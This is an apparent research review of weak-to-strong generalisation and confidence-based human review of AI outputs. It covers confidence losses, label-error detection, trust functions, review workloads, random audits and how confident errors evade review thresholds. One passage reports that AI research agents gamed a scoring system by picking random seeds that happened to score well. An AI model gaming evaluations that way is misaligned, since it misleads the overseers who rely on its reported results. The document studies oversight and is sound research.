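The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, a result the team called weak-to-strong generalisation. But much of the gap usually remained. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

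Ordinary training pushes the student to copy its supervisor's mistakes along with everything else. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term, called the auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the distance between a prediction and its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target:

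$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.95. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student keeps its answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. This fits the disagreement formula, because a student barely better than its supervisor will often be wrong when they disagree.

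However, the loss never estimates p or q. Rounding discards how confident the student was, so a "yes" at 0.6 can get the same target as a "yes" at 0.95. The method relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which was a reasonable assumption for GPT-4 and a GPT-2-level supervisor. It also pushes the student towards confident answers whether or not they are right, so the student's confidence may be less useful for review afterwards.

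To stop the student from answering "yes" to everything, the team set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". Setting the threshold this way requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be, and the team considers it feasible only for tasks with few possible answers.

Results with open models have been less impressive. EleutherAI, a research group, found consistent weak-to-strong generalisation on 21 datasets with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. Of the training changes it tried, only a version of the confidence loss may have consistently improved results.

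### Equal error rates, different results

Burns and colleagues found that students' performance varied enormously depending on which labels were wrong, even when the error rate was the same. They made one set of labels by reversing labels at random. In others they reversed the labels on the longest questions, on the shortest, or on the questions where a strong model was least confident.

Random errors do little harm because a student can average them out. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, most labels on any group of similar questions are still right, so a student fits them best by answering every question correctly. But if all the wrong labels are on long questions, the student can fit them by learning to reverse its answers on those questions. In the experiments, students learned this pattern much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

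A student that learns its supervisor's errors can no longer detect them. The model that is right 90% of the time initially disagrees with 180 of 200 wrong labels. If training teaches it to reproduce 150 of those 180, its disagreements can expose only the remaining 30, and it may now be confident in the 150 it learned.

There is good evidence that students copy some of their supervisors' errors in ordinary training. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The confidence loss reduced the problem, mainly by making students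 copy fewer mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This may not hold for human supervisors, because models learn from so much human writing that they may become very good at predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case of a predictable supervisor by putting its label in the prompt, where the student could read it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

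### When a student can correct its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must correct some of its teacher's errors. The argument starts from similar examples, or neighbours, such as two paraphrases of a film review. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student treats neighbours alike, it cannot copy the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong.

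They measure this with an expansion constant c. Roughly, any large enough group that makes up a share u of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share cu of the wrongly labelled ones. If the teacher mislabels a share α of a class, and the student always treats neighbours alike, then under some further conditions

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{student's disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

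The student is therefore certain to beat its teacher on that class if it disagrees with fewer than 3cα/2 of the labels.

To test this, Lang and colleagues used a very crude teacher. It labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. The table shows the worst of five training runs, and its fourth column is 3cα/2.

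| True class | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement | Disagreement must be below | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 25% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. This is consistent with the condition, since the measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones.

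This is discouraging for tasks beyond the supervisor's ability. If a supervisor gets nearly every question of a certain kind wrong, those questions have few correctly labelled neighbours, and the theorem guarantees nothing. More weak labels may not help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels does not generally converge on the right answers as the data grows.

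A student can also inherit its teacher's calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far apart the two can be. For yes-or-no questions it becomes

$$\left|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\right| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where d is the average KL divergence between their predictions, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The limit is tight only for very close imitation. It allows a difference of 10 percentage points in ECE when d is 0.01 and 31 points when d is 0.1.

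Yao and colleagues then trained small models for longer and longer on a weaker model's judgements of which reply was more harmless. The students' accuracy and ECE both moved towards the teacher's. The larger models started out worse calibrated than the teacher, so their calibration improved while their accuracy fell. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its much smaller teacher. A developer who tracked only calibration would have seen improvement, even though the student was coming to agree with the teacher in cases where disagreement could have exposed the teacher's errors.

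### Confident learning

Dataset builders faced a version of this problem long before they had strong language models, because people and automatic rules often mislabel training data. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed and which the CleanLab software implements, uses a model's predictions to find the likely mistakes:

1. Split the labelled examples into several parts. Predict the labels in each part with a model trained only on the others, so that no model has seen the label it is judging.
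2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Among the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, pick the most probable one. If it differs from the label, flag the example.
4. Remove the flagged examples or send them to an expert.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no", because the model is generally more confident in "no". The method then flags an example labelled "no" if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, but it doesn't flag an example labelled "yes" if the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9.

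These thresholds adjust for a model's overconfidence about a whole class, but not for overconfidence on hard questions in particular, which is the usual pattern. Holding out each label stops the model from memorising it, but the model can still learn a systematic error from similar examples in the other parts.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compared CleanLab and nine other kinds of detector on 19 text and tabular datasets. Each dataset had one version with random label errors and another labeled by imperfect rules, so that the errors followed patterns.

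The detectors were fairly useful for choosing which labels experts should correct. Correcting the 10% of labels that a detector rated least likely to be correct usually produced a better final model than correcting a random 10%. The detectors generally did worse on patterned errors than on random ones, and success on random errors did not predict success on patterned ones. No detector was clearly the best. Detectors also worked better on datasets where the underlying model was better at the task itself, which suggests they may work less well on harder tasks.

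Automatic filtering usually improved the final model when the researchers used correctly labeled data to choose how many examples to discard. It brought no improvement when they used data with the same kinds of error as the training set. In that case, the procedure most often chose to discard nothing, because it could not detect errors that followed the same pattern in both sets. George and colleagues point out that a developer who has correct labels might do better to train on them directly.

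Their models were linear classifiers and decision trees, so a strong language model might do better. The method would probably still need some trustworthy labels.

### Trust functions

A weak supervisor's own confidence may help identify its wrong labels. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the labels their supervisors were most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70–80%.

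Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with the teacher's activations. A trust function is a probe on the weak teacher's last-layer activations at the end of its answer. They trained the probe on questions with known answers, used it to score the teacher's answers to new questions, and trained the strong student only on the highest-scoring answers.

Their mathematics experiment approximates the case where correct labels exist only for easier tasks. They trained the trust function on MATH, a set of competition problems, applied it to the harder problems in Omni-MATH, and tested the students on AIME. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the trust function had an AUROC of 0.83 on Omni-MATH, and 69% of the labels it kept were correct.

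The table shows how much the students gained as a share of what they would have gained from training on correct labels. Unlike PGR, this measure starts from the student's performance before training, so it is not directly comparable with the figures from Burns and colleagues.

| Teacher and student (Qwen3) | Random selection | Token probability | Verbalised confidence | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
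| 1.7B and 4B | 72.5% | 81.7% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| 1.7B and 8B | 83.5% | 78.8% | 82.4% | 91.0% |
| 4B and 8B | 84.7% | 79.6% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| 8B and 8B | 83.2% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 89.2% |

Selecting labels with the trust function worked best for every pair, while selecting them by the teacher's verbalised confidence worked worse than selecting them at random, but the differences in accuracy were modest. For the first pair, the student solved 10.9% of AIME problems before training. After training, it solved 18.7% with labels selected by verbalised confidence, 19.6% with random selection, 22.0% with the trust function and 22.9% with correct labels. Random selection may have done so well partly because Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even with spurious rewards, a concern Uzunoğlu and colleagues raise.

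Trust functions also tend to keep easier examples. In a separate experiment on chess puzzles, the selected puzzles had lower difficulty ratings than the full set. The researchers compared this selection with a random selection of equally easy puzzles and with an ordinary random selection. The smallest student reached 25.4% accuracy with the trust function, 24.8% with equally easy puzzles and 22.1% with ordinary random selection, so easier puzzles explained much of its gain. They explained none of the gain for the largest student, which reached 44.1%, 35.9% and 38.1% respectively. Still, a filter that favours easy examples may leave few labels on the hardest problems.

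Trust functions failed to transfer when the kind of task changed. One trained on chess had an AUROC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.921 for one trained on MMLU. The chess-trained function was almost useless for finding wrong labels, even though its ECE of 0.034 made it look well calibrated.

The 0.921 average is probably too favourable because it includes near-perfect scores on ARC and OpenBookQA. MMLU's large auxiliary training set contains questions from both, so the trust function may have been trained on many of them. The other two scores in the average, 0.851 on SciQ and 0.761 on SocialIQA, are better evidence of how it performs on new datasets.

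Even a useful trust function may reject most labels if the standard is strict. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of checked labels from the target task to find a threshold that would keep errors at or below 10%, and only 16.1% of the labels passed.

A more basic limitation is that the method can't be used on labels from human supervisors. A trust function takes as input the activations of the teacher that produced the label, and a human has no such activations to provide. Finding errors in human labels would require other evidence, such as the strong model's disagreement with them.

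### Many weak labels or a few expert ones

Developers can also spend money on better labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between weak and expert labels when an expert label costs ten times as much. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama 3 8B first on labels from a much smaller model, then on correct labels, which stood in for expert labels.

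The table shows average results on three language tasks. Budgets are in units of one expert label. In the fourth column, the experts labelled the examples on which the model, after training on the weak labels, had the lowest confidence.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy, experts label uncertain examples | Accuracy, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
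| 65 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% | 86% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a very small budget, only expert labels with a large one, and a mixture in between. At a budget of 257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert ones. Larger models needed fewer expert labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU questions with about ten expert labels, so adding weak labels didn't help.

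Using the model's uncertainty to choose examples for the experts helped only at the budget of 257, by 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The confidence loss did not help at any budget. These results suggest that a modest number of expert labels can help more than a clever way of using weak labels, at least where experts can still answer correctly.

A model can learn to reproduce some of its supervisor's errors with confidence. Experts will miss these errors if they review only the examples the model is uncertain about or the labels it confidently contradicts, because the model confidently agrees with the wrong labels. Some of the expert budget should therefore go to labels chosen at random.

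### Estimating the reliability of each label

More recent methods estimate how reliable the model and the supervisor are on each example. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The models had to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

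One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, closely resembles the disagreement formula. It estimates the weak teacher's error rate on each example from the teacher's confidence, the strong model's preference and how stable that preference is when the prompt changes. It then combines the label and the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule. When the label looks unreliable, the result depends mostly on the strong model's preference. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, gives very little weight to examples where the weak label disagrees with a probe of the strong model's activations.

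The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks about tasks that nobody can grade. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them exploiting this by picking random seeds that happened to score well. Without an answer key, a developer would have no scores to guide the search.

The researchers also tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, where the tests included harder problems than the training data. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's initial judgements were much weaker.

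The team also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, though the team suspects that a better way of eliciting those preferences might have helped.

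## How much review a confidence trigger needs as tasks get harder

How much work a confidence trigger sends to experts depends mainly on how often the model is wrong and how well its confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. Harder tasks usually make both worse, so the review needed to keep errors rare can grow much faster than the error rate. With a fixed threshold, this can go unnoticed, because experts may receive about as many answers as before while far more errors reach users unreviewed.

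### From error discrimination to workload

A simple model turns an AUROC into a workload. Suppose the confidence scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution, and those of right answers follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. If the means are d standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold that catches a share r of the errors also flags a share f of the right answers:

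$$f = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(r) - d\right)$$

With an error rate of ε, the share of all answers that experts review is

$$b = \varepsilon r + (1-\varepsilon) f$$

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the same quantities to analyse a system in which one model screens work before another reviews it.

An AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a d of 0.78. A threshold that catches 80% of errors then also flags 52% of right answers, so at an error rate of 10%, experts review 55% of all answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed answers as ε(1 − r)/(1 − b), where ε is the overall error rate, r is the share of errors caught, and b is the share of answers reviewed. The last column below uses this formula.

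| AUROC | Right answers flagged | Answers to review | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 32% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 14% | 2.3% |

Experts would have to review 80% of answers to catch 80% of errors if confidence gave no useful signal, but only 8% if it ranked answers perfectly. These figures are only a guide, because real scores may not follow normal distributions. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, where the AUROC was 0.833, the less confident half of the answers contained 35 of the 38 errors, while the normal model predicts about 31.

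Catching 80% of errors is not enough once errors become common. At an AUROC of 0.85 and an error rate of 40%, catching 80% of them would still leave 15% of the unreviewed answers wrong. The next table shows how much experts would have to review to lower that share to 5%.

| AUROC | 10% of answers wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 47% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 46% | 81% |
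| 0.95 | 6% | 22% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 37% |

If a model's error rate quadruples while its AUROC stays at 0.85, it needs more than five times as much review, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

### The discrimination gap

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published AUROCs for factual questions and found that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and have improved less at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. In their simulation, withholding a model's least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also discards 52% of its right answers when the AUROC is 0.71. The loss is about 28% at 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

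These figures probably make the system look better than it is. The normal model also gives 52% if the system withholds 80% of its wrong answers, which suggests that the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. About 12% of the answers it still gives would then be wrong, and lowering that to 5% would mean discarding about 94% of its right answers. If experts reviewed the withheld answers instead, they would have to review 59% of all answers to meet the original target.

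Some recent systems score above this range, and others fall below it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 for GPT-6 Astra's confidence in its judgements of other models' answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.56 to 0.71 for the stated confidence of 16 systems on medical records.

### Equal accuracy, unequal workloads

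Chatrath and colleagues' study shows what these differences cost in practice. Each system answered 750 questions from patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The team used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They did not have clinicians review the flagged cases, and instead assumed that review would resolve 90% of them correctly. The reliability of the whole process is then

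$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the reviewers' success rate, here 0.9.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

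When choosing thresholds, the team aimed for 81% to leave a safety margin. Reaching that level by picking cases at random would have required reviewing about 48% of them with either system. Using confidence to pick cases therefore reduced review by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and two fifths for Sonnet 5. The formula also implies that 22% of GPT-5.4's unreviewed answers and 16% of Sonnet 5's were wrong, which few hospitals would accept.

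The gap depends heavily on what share of flagged cases the reviewers resolve. If they resolve 80%, GPT-5.4 needs review of 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 needs 41.6%. If they resolve all of them, the two systems need almost the same amount of review, at 27.2% and 25.6%. The gap also depends on which confidence values each model states, because a threshold can only fall between those values. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems but needed review of 61.9% of cases, while the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%.

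### When errors pass a fixed threshold

A confidence threshold that works on familiar questions can fail on harder ones if the model's confidence falls much less than its accuracy. This happened with a model trained with RLCR, whose mean confidence fell by about 10 points while its accuracy fell by 39.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 familiar questions wrong, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. A confidence threshold that sends 320 answers to experts catches 80 of the errors. On 1,000 harder questions, the model makes another 300 errors, and it is no less confident in them than in its right answers. All its confidence scores also fall by a tenth of a standard deviation.

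| | Familiar questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 400 |
| Answers reviewed | 320 | 353 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 173 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 227 |
| Error rate among unreviewed answers | 2.9% | 35% |

Reviews increase by only a tenth, while errors that reach users increase more than tenfold. Of the 300 new errors, 210 reach users.

Moving the threshold helps little. The AUROC on the harder questions is only 0.59, because three quarters of the errors now look like right answers. To catch 80% of the errors again, experts would have to review 76% of the answers, and 34% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

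Li and colleagues found a real case that is just as bad in JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. When JEV judged whether general responses contained false claims, with no reference text to check against, it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on the same responses, with an average confidence of 0.96.

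### When the trigger flags nearly everything

If confidence falls on harder tasks, a fixed confidence threshold catches more errors but may save little work. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdicts when its confidence was at least 0.9 and sent the others to GPT-6 Astra, which took the place of a human expert. On RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary comparisons between two answers, 25% of pairs went to Astra, and these contained 82% of JEV's errors. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, 65% went to Astra, and these contained 90% of JEV's errors. JEV was therefore 3.3 times as likely to be wrong on a pair sent to Astra as on a random pair in RewardBench, but only 1.4 times as likely in JudgeBench.

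In Chatrath and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the 76% target sent every case to review. With a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, because the assumed reviewers were right only 90% of the time. No threshold can make the process more reliable than the reviewers or the answers accepted without review, whichever are more reliable.

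Reviewing everything also makes sense only if review is worth its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and e the chance that the answer is wrong after review. Review lowers the expected cost only if

$$q < 1 - e - \frac{c}{L}$$

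If an error costs 100 times as much as a review and the reviewer's error rate, e, is 10%, review is worthwhile when the probability that the model's answer is correct, q, is below 0.89. If harder tasks raise e to 40%, the threshold falls to 0.59, so answers with q between 0.59 and 0.89 are no longer worth reviewing.

This rule assumes that e is the same for every answer, so reviewers can make right answers wrong. If they never do this but miss a fixed share m of the wrong answers, review is worthwhile whenever q is below 1 − c/(L(1 − m)). With m at 40%, that limit is 0.98. A developer setting a threshold therefore needs to know how often reviewers introduce errors as well as how often they miss them.

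### Random audits of unflagged answers

The simplest check on a threshold is to review a random sample of the answers it accepts. If a share p of these answers is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, so ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 answers. Detecting a high error rate takes far fewer. If 35% of the unflagged answers are wrong, as in the example above, a sample of ten has about a 99% chance of containing an error.

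In practice, audits are often too small to detect rare errors. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents select and read studies for a meta-analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps. If 1% of an agent's decisions were wrong, a sample of 30 would have only a 26% chance of including an error. The researchers describe these audits as a sanity check.

Auditors can use a model's confidence to group answers for sampling, even if they don't trust it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts answers into confidence bands, checks a random sample from each, and weights each band's results by its size. The estimate of overall accuracy is valid even if confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines the grouping. The estimate is also more precise if accuracy differs between bands.

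Other methods keep auditing as the tasks change. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) controls the error rate on decisions that arrive one at a time, without assuming that new tasks resemble old ones. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) used random audits to keep errors near a chosen level as AI labelled cells in tissue images, while up to 70% of the cells went without expert review. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, so errors can exceed that level for a while after tasks suddenly get harder.

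These methods generally assume the auditor's verdict is correct, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) states explicitly. An auditor who misses half the errors at random would need to check about 600 answers instead of 300, and one who makes the same mistakes as the model might find no errors in a sample of any size. A random audit also measures errors but removes few of them, since checking 5% of the unflagged answers finds at most about 5% of the errors among them.

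### Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty

A single threshold fitted to mixed tasks can work on average but fail on the hard ones. Li and colleagues chose one threshold for JEV using 96 checked pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the selected threshold was 0.7. On new pairs, the combined system was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench.

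They then tested separate thresholds on two new sets of difficult questions, with 100 checked pairs from each. They required even a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within two points. This gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. But JEV sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, and 89% on one of the two sets. With the old threshold of 0.9, JEV would have sent 60%, and the combined system would have scored 89.6%, a difference in accuracy small enough to be chance.

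Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level requires checked answers at every level and a way to tell how hard a task is before anyone checks the answer. Li and colleagues' rule also measures success relative to the reviewer. If reviewers are less accurate on harder tasks, the system can meet the rule while its accuracy falls.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can also send answers to experts when two models disagree. *EviSearch* (2026) does this with two agents that extract data from clinical trial papers into a table. The system flagged 15.6% of the table's cells, and these contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells chosen at random. To reach 98.0%, experts also had to check the cells that both agents had left empty, which brought the share of cells reviewed to 63.4%. These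 figures imply that the reviewers correct every error they see.

Disagreement was much less useful in a small fraud-detection experiment. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tried a rule that mainly escalated cases where an AI agent contradicted a clear result from a statistical classifier. The rule sent two of 60 cases to a human, and 19 of the 21 cases without a correct verdict went through unreviewed. The researchers devised the rule after seeing these cases, so even this result may be too favourable. Disagreement also misses the errors that capable models tend to share.

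### Adaptive allocation of human labels

Developers who want to know how accurate a model is on many tasks can save labels by checking some tasks more than others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, combine AI predictions with human labels to estimate an average for each task. If they knew in advance how much human answers vary after correcting for the AI's predictions, the best number of labels for task q would be proportional to

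$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where w_q is the task's importance, A_q is that remaining variance, and c_q is the cost of a label. Since A_q is unknown at the start, their method estimates it as labels arrive and sends the next label where it is likely to reduce error most for its cost.

In synthetic tests, the method matched the precision of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The best allocation gives each question labels in proportion to the square root of its remaining variance, which limits how uneven the split can be. That variance differed about tenfold between the easiest and hardest survey questions, so the hardest should get only about 3.2 times as many labels as the easiest.

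The method accounts for random differences between people's answers by averaging several labels, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. Because it only estimates averages, it can show a developer which kinds of task need more review, but not which individual answers to review.

### Whether confidence triggers can scale

The best argument that triggers can scale is that confidence may still rank answers well after its calibration fails, and that better tools can make each expert's review more effective. If the ranking holds, developers could adjust the threshold for harder tasks.

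There is some evidence that a model's confidence can still rank its answers usefully on unfamiliar or harder tasks. Faulkner and colleagues found useful rankings on unfamiliar datasets despite poor calibration, though AUROCs varied widely. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6's ranking held up fully, with an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on the harder JudgeBench, but JEV's AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.745.

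Even a moderate loss of discrimination can substantially increase the amount of review needed. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which film ratings a recommender system would get badly wrong. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films, though ordinary overfitting may explain some of the drop. In the normal model, if 10% of answers are wrong, a similar fall from 0.85 to 0.75 raises the share of answers that must be reviewed to catch 80% of errors from 32% to 49%.

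Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. *PairAudit* (2026) tested models that detect network attacks on traffic that included unfamiliar kinds of attack. Experts could review 10% of the cases. On one dataset, reviewing cases in the original order corrected an average of 225 errors. Using about 6% of those reviews to test a revised order, then adopting it, raised the average to 328. This requires reviewers who can reliably label the unfamiliar cases.

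Tools that raise reviewers' success rate could reduce the number of cases they need to review. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, the share of cases sent to review, averaged across all the reliability targets, was 76% when reviewers were assumed to succeed 80% of the time, 53% at an assumed 90%, and 39% at 100%.

The measured gains from such tools are smaller. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes a model had drawn around objects in street images. For half of them, the colour of each box showed how uncertain the model was about the box's edges. These participants were 7% faster, and their boxes overlapped with the correct ones by 89.0% on average, compared with 88.3% for the others. The benefits were larger on difficult images, but the researchers defined difficulty by the model's uncertainty, so the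 result provides little evidence about hard images on which the model is confident. The colours also made people less likely to edit boxes the model was sure about, which could cause them to miss more of its confident errors.

The main argument against triggers is that better reviewing can't catch errors that are never sent to reviewers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent, tool or verifier had flagged a problem in only 31% of them, although 72% contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. They estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence could have caught 74% of the failures.

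This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out runs in which a flag led to a successful repair. An AI model annotated the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with an independent judge to see whether the judge would have prevented the failures. The flags were also not based on a confidence threshold.

Li and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they measured what share of each model's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9.

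| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

On JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have missed 12% of JEV's errors but 68% of Gemini's. The objection is therefore serious for some models and fairly minor for others, at least on these tasks. JEV's share was low partly because its confidence fell on JudgeBench, which also meant that 65% of the pairs would have been sent for review.
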